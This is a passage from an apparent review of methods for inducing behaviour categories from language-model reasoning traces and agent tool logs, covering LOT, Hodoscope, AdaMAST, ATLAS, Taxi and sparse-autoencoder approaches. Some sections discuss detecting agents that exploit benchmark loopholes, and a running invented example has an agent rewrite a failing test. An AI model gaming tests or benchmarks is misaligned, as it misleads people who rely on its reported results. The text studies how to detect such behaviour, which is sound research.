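The coefficient $\beta_c$ shows how strongly feature $c$ points to A (if positive) or B (if negative). With the presence encoding, finding the feature multiplies the odds of A by $e^{\beta_c}$ if the other features stay the same.

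Suppose the list has a single feature, "checks the method against the constraints", which occurs in 60 of 100 traces from model A and 20 of 100 from model B. Among traces with the feature, the odds in favour of A are 60 to 20, or 3. Among traces without it, they are 40 to 80, or 0.5. The feature multiplies the odds by 6, so its coefficient is $\beta = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$. Guessing A when the feature occurs and B otherwise would be right for 140 of the 200 traces, or 70%. If the feature were equally common in both models, its coefficient would be zero and it would not help tell them apart.

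The fitted classifier then has to identify traces it has not seen. If it misclassifies any, the annotator receives those traces with the current list and looks for differences that the list lacks. The annotator's instructions require each addition to differ from the features already listed. The loop repeats with the longer list until the classifier makes no mistakes or the annotator finds no new differences.

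When LOT classifies a trace, the language model only labels the behaviours in it, and the regression identifies which model wrote it. Chen and colleagues separated the two jobs because reasoning traces are long. A trace from the AIME competition averages 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Three example traces from each model plus the two to be identified come to about 128,000 tokens, the most Llama-3.3 can process at once. LOT proposes features from only two traces at a time but can still use hundreds to evaluate them.

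### How well LOT tells models apart

Chen and colleagues collected 24,444 traces, nearly 34 times as many as the two programmers coded by hand. The traces came from twelve open-weight models. Six were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were QwQ-32B, AceReason-Nemotron-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Magistral-Small, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500, AIME and two sets of programming questions, CRUXEval and the execution part of LiveCodeBench, which test whether a model understands what code does.

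The main result is an accuracy of 80–100% in telling apart two models that differ in size, base model family, or training subject. Guessing would be right about half the time. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy increased with the difference in size between the two models.

The range fits models with different base models well. With the frequency encoding, LOT distinguished AceReason from Magistral-Small with 80–92% accuracy, depending on the question set, and from Phi-4-reasoning-plus with 80–100%. Both 80% results are for AIME, where a single trace can noticeably shift the accuracy because the 2024 and 2025 competitions have only 60 questions combined.

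Related models are harder to tell apart. AceReason's developers made it by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with reinforcement learning, and LOT distinguished the two with only 65% accuracy on MATH-500, though with 95% on LiveCodeBench. LOT's accuracy in distinguishing AceReason from Qwen3-14B, which also has a Qwen base, ranged from 67% on AIME to 92% on the programming questions. The 80–100% range therefore doesn't apply to every pair on every task. It is least reliable for a model and its own predecessor, which researchers would need to compare to study the effects of training.

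The choice of encoding matters most for long traces. Both encodings distinguished AceReason from Magistral-Small with 91% accuracy on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, the frequency encoding reached 88%, while the presence encoding fell to 55%, hardly better than guessing. A long trace probably contains most behaviours at least once, so knowing that a model backtracked somewhere does little to identify the model. Chen and colleagues infer that models may use similar strategies on hard questions but differ in how often they use each one.

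Chen and colleagues also gave Llama-3.3 labelled example traces and asked it directly which model wrote a new one. For AceReason and Magistral-Small on LiveCodeBench, it answered correctly 45–63% of the time, depending on the number of examples. But for AceReason and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on CRUXEval, it reached 97%, close to LOT's 99%. Some models' traces evidently differ in ways that are obvious from a few examples, and for those models the main benefit of LOT is a readable list of the differences.

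The list can show how two models differ even when they score the same. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answer about 98% of LiveCodeBench questions correctly. Judging by the features, Qwen3-14B spends more steps running through the code with example inputs, while QwQ-32B spends more on analysing the input parameters and what they contribute to the output.

Labelling other features is closer to grading the reasoning than describing it. The smaller Qwen3 models apply incorrect theories or reason in circles more often than Qwen3-32B does. To label these errors correctly, Llama-3.3 has to recognise a misused principle of chemistry, and it may have less relevant knowledge than the models whose reasoning it labels.

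### Summarising variety or separating two models

The two methods would give different lists even for the same traces, because they keep categories for different reasons. Lee and colleagues want a compact summary of how responses vary. They keep a contrast if the annotator proposes it often enough, in similar enough words, to form a cluster, even if it doesn't distinguish any of the models. LOT adds features to tell model A from model B. If both models check their answers equally often, there is no reason for checking to appear on LOT's list, even if it contributes a lot to their success. A reader who took the list as a full description would wrongly conclude that neither model checked its answers.

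Each of LOT's lists also covers only one pair of models on one set of questions, and twelve models make 66 pairs. CoT Encyclopedia applies the same dimensions to every model in the collection, so it suits comparing many models at once.

LOT offers better evidence that its categories correspond to something in the traces, because a feature that the annotator imagined in one pair will not help to classify hundreds of others. However, any regular difference will improve the classifier, even a favourite opening phrase, and high accuracy doesn't prove that the annotator has named the difference correctly.

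Chen and colleagues also warn that LOT may stop before it has found every difference. If model A always writes a plan and double-checks its answer, and model B does neither, the classifier makes no mistakes once the list includes planning. The loop then ends, even if nobody has recorded the double-checking. Unlike a grounded theorist, who continues until saturation, LOT can finish as soon as it has enough features to identify the models. The risk is greatest when two models are very different, because one or two features may be enough to tell them apart. A researcher who wanted a fuller list could remove the features already found and run the loop again, or ask for new differences even after the classifier has stopped making mistakes.

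## Deriving categories from tool calls and agent actions

CoT Encyclopedia and LOT both analyse text in which a model reasons towards an answer. An agent's trace may contain such text too, but it also records what the agent did. Each tool call is a discrete action, logged with the tool's name, arguments and output. If an agent runs a test suite, the log contains that call, whereas the sentence "let me verify this" can appear in a trace without any verification. The analyst still has to work out why the agent ran the tests.

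Tool results come from outside the model, so a pattern in the traces may reflect a tool more than the agent. Dar describes a cluster of searches that had all returned nothing because a faulty tool was reporting valid search patterns as non-matches. How an agent reacts to a result is a better guide to its habits. Among the four agents that judged security warnings, DeepSeek R1 usually switched to another tool after a failed call (60% of cases), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually adjusted the same call (55% and 62%).

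The task also strongly influences what an agent does. Dar used cosine similarity to compare how often each behaviour occurred in different runs. Two models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, but one model working on two warnings scored only 0.29, not much more than unrelated runs (0.23).

Embeddings of raw text tend to group segments by topic rather than behaviour. Tool calls make this worse because they are full of file names, library names and error messages that differ between projects even when the agents are doing the same thing.

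### Summarising what and why

One remedy is to rewrite each action in general terms before embedding it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes software that does this to help people find misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for, such as an agent exploiting a loophole in a benchmark. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, summarises each tool call and its result in two lines of about ten words each. The first line describes what the agent did, and the second, beginning with "For", gives the probable reason.

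The prompt tells the summariser to leave out names of libraries, files and functions, as well as unusual nouns copied from the result, because these would dominate the embedding and create false clusters. For a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, the prompt recommends a summary about reading a range of lines to inspect the surrounding logic, not one that mentions registry code and cache clearing. The summariser must describe a failed action as a failure. It must also ignore any commands inside the trace, since those were meant for the agent.

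Zhong and colleagues refined this prompt on 19 hand-picked actions, some of which did the same thing in different projects or with different tools. They adjusted the wording until similar actions had similar embeddings and different ones did not. None of the examples involved cheating, so they did not tune the prompt to the misbehaviour they later looked for. But they decided which actions counted as similar, and that decision affects every later cluster.

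The "why" line is a guess, because the prompt supplies only one action and its result. In the invented repair of the shop's website, the agent ran code twice, first to reproduce the fault and later to test its change. A summariser given each run separately may not be able to distinguish these purposes. It would probably identify the rewritten test as a change to an expected value, but its input would not show that the test had just failed or that the test was right. Hodoscope users can still recover the lost detail by opening the original action.

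Summarising is also the main expense, because it takes one model call per action. For 11,855 actions, the whole analysis cost about $35.

### Comparing groups before naming anything

Hodoscope plots the summaries on a map and leaves a person to name the categories, whereas most pipelines cluster the summaries and ask a model to name the clusters. An embedding model first turns each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The software then adds slightly shifted copies of vectors from the smaller groups, so that the largest group does not dominate the map. An algorithm called t-SNE, designed to keep nearby vectors close together, reduces each vector to two coordinates, and the software discards the copies.

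The groups are the important part. They might be several models on the same benchmark, or one model under different conditions. For each group, Hodoscope estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps, which gives a smooth surface that is high where many actions lie close together. Then it computes the difference between groups:

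$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Here $p$ is a point on the map, $g$ is the group of interest and $K$ is the number of groups. The first term, $\hat{f}_g(p)$, is the estimated density of group $g$ at that point. The sum divided by $K-1$ is the average density of all the other groups, $g'$. Each density describes how a group's actions are distributed, not how many there are, so a group does not stand out merely because it is large.

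Suppose three models have densities of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point on the map. Subtracting the mean density of the other two models gives $0.09 - 0.03 = 0.06$ for the first model, so actions of this kind make up a larger share of its behaviour than the average for the others. For the second model the difference is $0.02 - 0.065 = -0.045$. The map shows positive values in red and negative ones in blue.

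A reviewer selects a group, opens a few actions in a red area, and decides what they have in common and whether it matters. Nobody names a category before this step. Zhong and colleagues used this method to find a previously unknown loophole in Commit0, a coding benchmark.

For reviewers who prefer a list to a map, the software can rank the actions. The first is the one with the largest density difference. After that, each action $i$ gets the score

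$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is its position, $w$ converts the density difference into a positive weight, and $S$ is the set of actions already on the list. The second factor is the distance to the nearest of these. An action therefore ranks high if it is typical of the group and unlike those the reviewer has already seen, which saves reading twenty copies of the same command.

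This approach depends on finding a suitable comparison. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaviour equally common in every group produces little or no difference, and that one occurring in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. LOT also misses behaviour that is equally common in both models, since it looks only for what distinguishes them. But LOT tests whether its named features identify traces it has not seen, while the density difference is a visual guide rather than a statistical test. Groups that worked on different tasks could also differ solely because of the tasks, which strongly affected behaviour in Dar's data.

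### Fixed axes with induced codes inside them

Unlike Hodoscope, which helps a person notice something, AdaMAST produces a list that other software can use. Some of the researchers behind MAST developed it and describe it in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026). AdaMAST reads the traces of one agent system and lists that system's recurring failures, giving each a name, a description and the kind of evidence that would show it. Programs that choose between an agent's attempts, or revise its instructions, can then refer to the same list.

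The design is a mixture of deductive and inductive coding. The individual failure codes come from the pipeline, but they all belong to three axes that its developers fixed in advance. The axes correspond to where a developer would make the repair:

- System-level failures call for a change to the software around the agents or to how it coordinates them. One example from a mathematics benchmark is an answer that breaks the required format.
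- Role-specific failures call for a change to one agent's job. In the same system, a coordinator combined results that contradicted one another.
- Domain-specific failures call for better knowledge of the subject, as when an agent counted combinations wrongly.

The first phase, analysis, establishes what the system does. A language model reads a sample of traces and describes the subject matter and its common errors. It also identifies the agents, their roles and how they are connected. Ordinary code detects signs of trouble such as truncated output, loops, refusals and tool errors.

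In the second phase, curation, the model proposes codes for each axis separately, in two passes that the pipeline then combines. The third phase, consolidation, removes codes duplicated across axes, checks that each code is on the right axis, rejects codes without support and looks for gaps. The pipeline has no target number of codes. Across 203 lists, the median number of codes fell from 24 at the proposal stage to 20 at the end, though 15 lists grew.

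Cemri and colleagues say that every code comes from the traces and none from a person, but only the role-specific codes come entirely from the traces. For the system-level and domain-specific axes, the language model lists likely failures before individual traces are searched for evidence of them, and the pipeline keeps only those the traces support. When the system under study had no distinct roles, as with a simple solver and verifier for mathematical theorems, all 13 codes belonged to these two axes. A model that starts with a list of likely failures may find evidence for them too easily, much as a researcher with a fixed list might.

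The three axes have little empirical support. Cemri and colleagues compared the full structure with a flat list of codes and found it better by 3.3 percentage points on one benchmark and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was conclusive. They describe the axes as a practical scaffold, not the best possible division. The main benefit of the axes is that they give the same headings to two lists that share few codes.

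That benefit matters because the codes vary a great deal. Cemri and colleagues compared the lists for six subject areas, dividing the number of codes two lists share by the number that occur in either. The average overlap was only 0.14, but it rose to 0.50 when they mapped the codes onto a fixed set of general failures, such as looping or running out of context. They take the low figure as evidence that each list adapts to its subject. However, two lists induced for the same subject would probably differ somewhat too, so the subject may not explain all of the difference.

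### Six questions about each run

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, also fix the headings and derive what goes under them from the data, but they cover behaviour in general, not only failures. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and varied its instructions, time limit and underlying model. To find out how these changes affected its behaviour, they had a language model describe every trajectory along six dimensions: the result, the main error, use of the specialist models provided, checking of the work, planning and exploration, and quality of execution.

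The descriptions are free text. For the checking dimension, for example, the annotator is instructed to describe what the agent did to check its work, regardless of what the agent had been told to do. The pipeline then embeds the descriptions and clusters each dimension separately with HDBSCAN. The annotator names each cluster from a sample and moves task-specific details into a separate note. The annotator then reviews all the names in a dimension together and merges them into at most eight categories, a limit no dimension reached. Each trajectory gets one category per dimension.

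Clustering within a dimension avoids the common problem of one similarity between runs hiding their differences. If the pipeline embedded one general summary of each run, it might group two runs because both crashed, even though only one had checked its work carefully. With a separate description for each dimension, the pipeline can put those runs in the same cluster for result and in different clusters for checking.

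The categories showed that access to a scoring tool affected how often agents checked their work more than instructions did, a difference that scores alone would have hidden. Wiedmann and colleagues asked some agents to verify their answers, with varying strictness. The share of runs that checked answers against reference data was 19% with no request and only 22% with the strictest one, and about three quarters of runs checked only the answer's format. When agents had a tool that scored their current answer, the share checking against reference data roughly tripled, regardless of the instructions. Wiedmann and colleagues note that part of this increase is simply the use of the new tool.

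HDBSCAN normally leaves unusual items outside every cluster, but this pipeline adds them to the most similar one, so a rare behaviour is counted under a common category. The annotator is also given the run's score and the intended solution. This helps it recognise errors, but it could also lead it to describe the planning of a failed run less favourably. A link between a category and success may therefore come partly from showing the annotator the score.

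### A gate for consistent use

Induced codes are of little use if annotators apply them differently. AdaMAST therefore tests each new list of codes before accepting it. Four annotator models label five held-out traces. Each model first looks for errors independently, and an error counts if at least two models support it. The models then place the errors on the three axes, assign codes, and discuss the codes for at most two rounds. They keep shared notes on decision rules, clear examples and pairs of codes they tend to confuse.

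The list passes when the average Cohen's kappa over the six possible pairs of annotators reaches 0.75. Kappa, which Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also used for their labels, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two annotators each put 60% of failures in one area and 20% in each of two others. They would agree by chance on $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44$ of the failures. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is

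$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} = 0.75$$

If both had put 90% of the failures in one area and 5% in each of the other two, they would be expected to agree about 81.5% of the time by chance, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.24. A threshold on kappa is therefore stricter than one on the percentage of matching labels.

A second measure, coverage, reflects how many of the failures the list can label and must reach 0.70. If the list falls short, the pipeline merges overlapping codes, adds codes for failures that don't fit, or rewrites unclear ones, and the annotators try again on five more traces. There are at most five rounds.

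Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows only that annotators can use the list consistently, not that its codes are correct. Models trained on similar text may well share a mistake, such as treating harmless repetition as a failure, and their agreement would make the mistaken labels look more reliable. Cemri and colleagues looked for evidence of correctness by comparing labels with those of human experts on TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent traces.

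The threshold is less demanding than it looks, even as a measure of consistency. It applies to broad failure areas, so two annotators count as agreeing if they both decide that an agent lacked knowledge of the subject, even if they choose different codes for the error. The annotators also settle which errors to count before they classify them, and they learn from shared notes. A newcomer with only the written definitions might agree with them less. Merging codes that annotators confuse is one way to meet the threshold, so it may remove distinctions that are hard to apply but worth keeping.

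### Labels as states in a sequence

Researchers can use categories to count how often an agent does something. Because actions come in a definite order, they can also use the categories to describe what the agent does next and its whole strategy. To do this, *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) first labels every step and then fits a model of the sequence.

A language model labels the runs in three steps. First, it reads the interactions from all the runs in batches and proposes separate labels for each action and each result. The label for an action may include its target, and the label for a result combines how useful the result was with what it concerned. Since the batches produce many labels for the same thing, the model then reads the complete list and merges synonyms. Finally, it goes through each run again and assigns every step one action label and one result label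 from the shorter list.

An algorithm called Alergia builds a Markov chain from these sequences. A Markov chain is a set of states with probabilities for moving from one to another. Alergia first arranges the runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. It then merges points in the tree from which the runs continue in similar ways. Each probability is a proportion, so if an agent leaves a state ten times and edits the code next in seven of those cases, that transition has a probability of 0.7.

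Merging states by what happens next lets the same pair of labels appear in more than one state. In the invented repair, an agent that runs the tests and sees a failure might search for the fault early in a run but rewrite the test late in a run. The chain can keep these as two states, while a simple count would treat them as one behaviour.

Dar's data suggest that such hidden differences may sometimes be small. With 29 categories of behaviour, the uncertainty about what an agent would do next was about 4.2 bits. Knowing its current behaviour lowered this to about 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous one removed at most another 0.02 bits. A chain that uses only the current label would lose little information on these data. The two studies used different agents, tasks and labels, so this doesn't show that the extra states in ATLAS are unnecessary.

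Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are, and they used DeepSeek V4 Flash as both the agent and the annotator. Labelling errors matter more for a chain than for a count, because one wrong label changes both the transition into the step and the transition out of it. The chains are also large for the amount of data. One has 57 states but comes from 20 runs of at most 20 turns, an average of at most about seven steps per state, so many of its probabilities must be estimated from only a few cases.

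They point out that only the first part of the labelling, finding categories from scratch, is difficult enough to need a powerful model. Assigning steps to existing categories is ordinary classification, which a smaller model can do, so adding more runs later takes fairly little compute.

### Sorting every step cheaply

Running even a small language model on every step becomes expensive when a company's agents produce millions of steps. The simplest version of Taxi, which Dar developed for the security company Rival, instead embeds every step, runs k-means once on the embeddings, and calls a language model only to name each cluster from a small sample. In the more careful version, a coding agent directs the process, reads samples, splits and merges clusters, and may write some of the categories itself.

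Taxi has three ways to assign a step to a category:

| Assignment by | How a step gets its category | Cost | Steps left without a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The nearest cluster centre wins | One embedding per step | None, if they have embeddings |
| Surface pattern | The first matching text pattern wins | No model needed | Those that match no pattern |
| Definition | A model chooses the written description that fits | A model decision per step | Those for which the model is unsure or chooses "none of these" |

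Grouping by proximity in the embedding is useful when nobody knows yet what the categories should be. However, items may be close together because their code is about the same subject, as happened with the security warnings. A person who wants to check why an item was assigned to a cluster can also only look at the examples near the cluster's centre.

Patterns work better on agent steps than they would on ordinary prose, because tool names, arguments and error messages recur in nearly the same form. A pattern for "file not found" will catch most steps with that message and very little else. Patterns handle meaning badly, though. Dar notes that a pattern for sanitised input (input that a program has made safe) also matches a sentence explaining why the protection is insufficient. The order of the patterns also matters, because a step that matches two of them is assigned to the first.

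Assignment by definition can deal with both problems. Taxi does this with what Dar calls a decision model, which answers a question with one of several fixed options and a probability instead of writing text. It costs less than a language model that generates an answer, but more than the other two methods. The model also has to process the steps again if someone rewrites a definition, whereas a new pattern or cluster centre takes little extra work.

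Users can combine the methods in a tree, as long as all the categories under one parent use the same method. For example, a pattern might first select every search, and a decision model might then sort the searches by purpose. The more expensive method then runs only on the steps that need it.

Dar also tried building the categories with a decision model, to classify the mistakes of the four agents. This pipeline masked file names, paths and programming languages instead of summarising the steps, and it was told never to base a category on the project or the type of vulnerability. From the 594 steps most likely to contain a mistake, it produced 28 categories, including one for treating a failed search as confirmation of the agent's conclusion. Dar calls this method experimental. The evidence for Taxi as a whole is mainly examples from the company that makes it, although several, such as the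 faulty search tool, are easy to understand and would be hard to find by reading single runs.

### Who proposes, who names and what stays fixed

| Method | Segment | Who proposes the categories | Who names them | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | One tool call and its result | A reviewer, guided by density differences | The reviewer | The groups and the form of the summaries |
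| AdaMAST | A whole trace, with evidence from particular steps | A language model | The same model | The three axes |
| ATLAS | One action and its result | A language model | The same model | The form of the labels |
| Taxi, simple version | One message, tool call or result | k-means | A language model | The number of clusters |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | A whole trajectory, described six times | HDBSCAN, from a model's descriptions | A language model | The six dimensions and the limit of eight categories |

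Segment size limits what the categories can express. An annotator that reads a whole run can notice that an agent gave up too early or never tested its work, which no single tool call shows. But it usually reports only that this happened, whereas labels on single steps let researchers count a behaviour and see when it happened and what followed.

When clustering is used to propose the initial categories, it tends to overlook rare behaviour. A language model can propose a category after seeing one striking case, but that case may not be typical, so the pipeline needs a later check, such as AdaMAST's search for supporting evidence.

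A method's fixed parts limit which behaviours it can record. AdaMAST cannot record a clever strategy that succeeds, because all three of its axes are for failures. Wiedmann and colleagues could record one under planning, but they would miss a habit that none of their six questions covers. Hodoscope has no fixed headings to limit it in this way, but its users also have no list for comparing studies.

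Each method would handle the rewritten test in the invented repair differently. Taxi's simple version might well group it with other steps about dates. Hodoscope would highlight it if one model rewrote tests more often than the others. ATLAS could show that it tends to follow a failed test, if the annotator had given such edits their own label. AdaMAST could include it as a failure if the traces contained enough evidence. The annotator in the last method would probably catch even a single case, because it is instructed to consider whether the agent seems to have gamed the task when describing a result. This instruction works like a fixed list, since someone had to think of the possibility beforehand.

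## The case for clustering the model's internal activations instead of its text

The methods so far start from what a model wrote or which tools it called. A third approach clusters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and uses a language model only to name the groups. Its proponents want to categorise the process that produced the text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* presents this as a way to avoid the assumptions of both researchers and annotator models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, add that the same word can play different roles in different contexts, and that many behaviours are hard to define by their wording.

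### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list, taking earlier tokens into account. The list at a given layer is the token's activation, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it has 1,536 numbers. Activations come from the model under study and help determine what it writes next, whereas the embeddings in earlier sections came from a separate model that read the finished text.

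Researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder, which researchers have also applied to reinforcement-learning runs, is a small neural network that looks for such directions. It learns to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. In the version that *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses, the two steps are

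$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives the activation $x$ a score for every direction, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ and uses no labels.

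This sparse autoencoder has between 5 and 50 directions, whereas most have thousands. It uses three directions per sentence ($K = 3$), and each sentence goes into the category of its highest-scoring direction. With so few directions, the autoencoder has to use them for the largest differences between sentences, which makes it a clustering method. If it could use only one direction per sentence, always at the same strength, it would do much the same as k-means.

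### Finding and scoring the categories

The researchers first published the method in October 2025. They gave 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark covering many subjects, to "thinking" models, which have had extra training to reason at length. They split the traces into 430,122 sentences and averaged each sentence's token activations. For each model, they tried six layers and ten different numbers of categories, for 60 possible taxonomies.

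OpenAI's o4-mini named each category after reading the 100 sentences that most strongly activated the category's direction and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. The prompt includes instructions to identify a cognitive function, and also to look for common linguistic patterns and mention recurring words or phrases. It has an optional section for five example categories.

A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged each taxonomy by three criteria:

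- Consistency: the judge reads a category's description and decides which sentences from inside and outside the cluster belong to it. The score is the average F1, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are right with the share of true members it finds.
- Completeness: the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well sentences fit their assigned categories.
- Independence: the judge rates how similar each pair of categories is, and the score is the share of pairs that it considers functionally distinct.

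The researchers rescaled the scores within each model and averaged them, so a high score means only that a taxonomy did better than the others for the same model. Scores tended to rise with the number of categories, so the researchers looked for the point where further categories added little. The paper's first version gives this point as 10–20 categories in one place and 15–25 in another. People who repeated some of the judgements agreed moderately with the judge (kappa or correlation of 0.45–0.52), and much more closely on well-defined categories.

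The researchers also tried to use the directions to measure how independent the categories were. The cosine similarities between directions were close to 1 in every configuration, so this measure could not help them choose one, and they relied on the judge's assessment of the descriptions. The evidence that the categories are distinct therefore comes from text, which is awkward for a method meant to find what the text doesn't show.

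Two of the published lists, grouped by purpose, look like this:

| Purpose | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in the problem | Listing Given Data | Problem Restatement; Summarizing Problem Details |
| Recalling knowledge | Stating Background Knowledge; Recalling Standard Equations; Conceptual Elaboration | Recalling Background Knowledge; Invoking Known Equations |
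| Organising the work | Outline Headings; Stepwise Analysis | Metacognitive Self-Prompts; Identifying Additional Factors |
| Calculating | Performing Calculation Steps; Calculation Steps | Numeric Computation; Algebraic Transformation |
| Proposing ideas | – | Suggesting Possibilities; Proposing Possible Explanations |
| Doubting and checking | – | Acknowledging Uncertainty; Reevaluation Signals; Validating Reasoning Steps |
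| Arguing about law | Issue Spotting | Articulating Intermediate Legal Conclusions |
| Concluding | Conclusion Statements | Stating Intermediate Results |

The second list has separate categories for admitting doubt, interrupting a line of thought and confirming a result, which a short fixed list might group together as verification. The first list has two categories for calculation that are hard to tell apart, and none for checking. That doesn't prove that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B never checks its work, because its list has only ten categories and comes from a different layer. The researchers also say their lists lean towards mathematical reasoning.

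### Steering a base model

Researchers can test a category of activations by steering a model towards it and watching what changes. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes. The directions that best describe the differences between sentences may have little effect on behaviour, so *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* trains a separate vector for each category.

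The final version of the study, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers nine pairs of base and thinking models. For each pair, the researchers found the tokens in the thinking model's traces that the base model would not have chosen. They sorted these tokens by the category active in the thinking model at that point, and trained each category's vector to make the base model choose the thinking model's token. In the resulting hybrid, the base model generates the answer, while the thinking model determines which vector to apply and when.

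They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B scored 71.5%, the thinking model 93.4% and the hybrid 90.7%. The hybrid therefore recovered 19.2 of the 21.9 points between the base and thinking models, or about 88%, although it steered only 6.9% of tokens. Average recovery was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only 11% for four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation also teaches new ones. They concede that the 11% figure could instead mean that their method of finding vectors works badly for models trained by imitation.

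The October 2025 version made the claim about thinking models in general and reported recovery of up to 91%, though none of the steered models had been trained by reinforcement learning alone. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K, recovery was 81.8% in that version and 31.8% in the final one. The base model scored 92.6% in the October version, only 2.2 points behind the thinking model, and 69.4% in the final version. These percentages evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

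The most useful result for judging the categories is a control experiment on two of the models. Recovery was about 77% with the category the autoencoder selected and 20–28% with a random one, so the clusters pick up differences that matter for solving problems. This doesn't show that the names are right, or that the clusters had to come from activations. The first version says that other clustering methods, or even a list written by hand, would probably have worked about as well for steering.

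### RISE

For their method, RISE, Zhang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 directions on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers to 500 mathematics questions. They took the activation at the separator that ends each step, when the model has processed the whole step, instead of averaging over a sentence.

There were too many directions to read as a list, so Zhang and colleagues interpreted them by having GPT-5 label every step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking or other, and recording which directions were most active for each label. On a two-dimensional map, the directions for reflection and backtracking lay in compact regions and the rest were scattered. Measured by silhouette score, both behaviours were clearly separated from other steps, but only modestly from each other. The autoencoder found its directions without labels, but Zhang and colleagues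 interpreted them using two behaviours that researchers had already listed.

They then averaged the directions specific to reflection into one direction $w$ of length 1, and changed the activation $h$ at the end of each step:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w\,(w^\top h)$$

The product $w^\top h$ measures how far the activation points in the reflection direction. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes that component, and a positive $\alpha$ enlarges it. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the model normally averaged 90.5 reflection steps. Removing the component lowered the average to 73.6, and setting $\alpha = 1$ raised it to 131.0. On science questions from GPQA-Diamond, removing the same component lowered the count from 53.2 to 45.4, and enlarging it raised the count to 62.8.

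Zhang and colleagues also report a behaviour that they consider new, confidence. They searched for directions that make the model surer of its next token, by lowering the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. Entropy is low when one token is much more likely than the others. Steering with the directions they found reduced reflection on the AIME problems from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy went from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question in thirty. When they instead adjusted the mix of three confidence directions for each question, accuracy improved by up to 4.66 points and the model used fewer tokens.

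Confidence is a good example of a property that no list of words defines. But Zhang and colleagues chose it before they searched, because earlier research had linked entropy to reasoning. Their result shows that an autoencoder can supply directions for a property someone already has in mind, but not that it can find a behaviour nobody had thought of.

### Activations also encode wording

A model computes its activations from words and uses those activations to choose the next word, so they contain information about wording. They also reflect other surface properties. Zhang and colleagues found that the directions active in responses under 1,000 tokens clustered separately from those active in responses over 8,000. In the lists above, two categories are specific to legal questions, and Metacognitive Self-Prompts consists of phrases such as "let me think" but not the thinking that follows them.

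Zhang and colleagues compared the labels from three language models with a list of keywords, including "wait", "make sure" and "alternatively". The keywords agreed with each model on more than 85% of steps, and the researchers take this as evidence that the labels are reliable. The agreement also suggests that a count of reflection steps may be partly a count of words like "wait". The overlap for reflection alone could be lower, since the figure includes all the steps that show neither reflection nor the other labelled behaviour. However, the models saw each step in isolation, so they had little besides its wording to go on.

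Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the problem directly. They looked at individual directions, usually called features, in autoencoders with at least 16,384 features each. In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, counting weak effects. In the main results, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect.

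Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, they had it generate a hypothesis about what the feature detected, non-reasoning text that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. This produced counterexamples for every feature. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

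They also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an autoencoder represents an activation $h$ with perpendicular directions $W$ and pays a penalty for every score it uses:

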